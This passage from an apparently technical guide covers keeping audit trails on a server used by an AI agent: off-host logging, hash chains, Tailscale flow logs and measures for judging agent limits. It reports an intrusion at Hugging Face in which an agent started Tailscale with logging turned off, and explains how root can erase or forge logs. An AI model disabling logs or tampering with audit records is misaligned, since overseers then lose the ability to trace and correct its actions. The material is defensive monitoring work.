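Shared or untraceable access seems to be common. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They caution that such surveys may reflect commercial interests.

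### Getting the records off the host

Root can delete the logs on app1, so the server has to send each record to another machine immediately. If it copied the logs every five minutes, an attacker as fast as the one Sysdig recorded could delete the records before the next copy.

The receiving machine should let app1 add records but not change or delete them, and the agent should have no account there. If the agent uses the log server for diagnosis, as suggested earlier, the audit records must go to a different machine. The records also need protection because commands and their arguments can contain passwords.

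Hash chains can make tampering visible. Each record rᵢ gets a hash that also covers the previous record's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

In a hash-chained log, changing one record changes its hash and every later one. But an intruder with root can recalculate the rest of the chain or delete its last records, so tampering is detectable only if another machine already has a recent hash.

Any account with a shell can also write false entries to the system log, including entries that appear to come from the SSH server. The systemd journal adds the sender's real user ID to each entry, so investigators should search by that field instead of the program name in the message.

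The intrusion at Hugging Face shows how connections can still be logged when an intruder controls the machine at one end. The agent started Tailscale on its own sandboxes with an option that switches off their logs. According to Tailscale, its network flow logs, if a customer has enabled them, record each connection at both ends, so every Hugging Face machine the sandboxes contacted could still report the connection. A monitoring system can raise an alert when only one end reports a connection, though Tailscale concedes that setting this up takes considerable work.

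The same comparison works for certificates. The issuer records the serial number of every certificate it signs, and app1 records the serial number at every login. If app1 accepts a serial number that the issuer has no record of, somebody may have stolen the CA key. The receiving machine should also raise an alert when app1 stops sending records, since an intruder may have turned off logging.

### Measures for judging the limits

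Surapani and colleagues propose several measures for systems that control what agents may do. On app1, the team could estimate them like this:

| Measure | How to estimate it on app1 |
|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | The share of forbidden actions and planted instructions that fail, tested on a copy of the server |
| Legitimate actions refused | The share of requests needed for a task that app1 refused |
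| Burden on people | Approvals, manual repairs and hours spent updating rules each week |
| Delay | The time from a request to the finished work, including the wait for approval |
| Quality of the audit record | The share of randomly chosen commands that the logs connect to a task and a person |

The first two measures need to be read together, because a system can stop every attack by refusing everything, or avoid refusing legitimate work by allowing everything. Surapani and colleagues observe that studies almost always omit wrongful refusals. The team can find many of them by checking the dispatcher's log for rejected requests that the agent needed, but the log doesn't show work that people stopped giving to the agent because it kept failing.

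Even if all 60 independent attack attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about 5%, because at that rate there is roughly a 5% chance that all 60 would fail ((1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real attackers also adapt to the limits they find, so a fixed set of tests probably underestimates how often attacks succeed. The harm a successful attack could do matters too. An instruction that makes `agent-read` print a log is much less serious than one that makes `agent-deploy` install a malicious version, and Surapani and colleagues criticise benchmarks that count only how often a model obeys.

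Software that interprets a task before allowing each action may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds per decision, by one estimate, which adds up over hundreds of actions. File permissions and `sudo` rules take far less time. On app1, nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the developer to approve a release, so reducing it usually means requiring fewer approvals or reviewing releases less carefully.

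To test the audit record, someone who didn't set up the logs can pick 20 commands from the past month and try to name the task and the person behind each. Surapani and colleagues want the system itself to link commands to tasks and people. If the investigator has to ask coworkers what they remember, the command counts as untraced.
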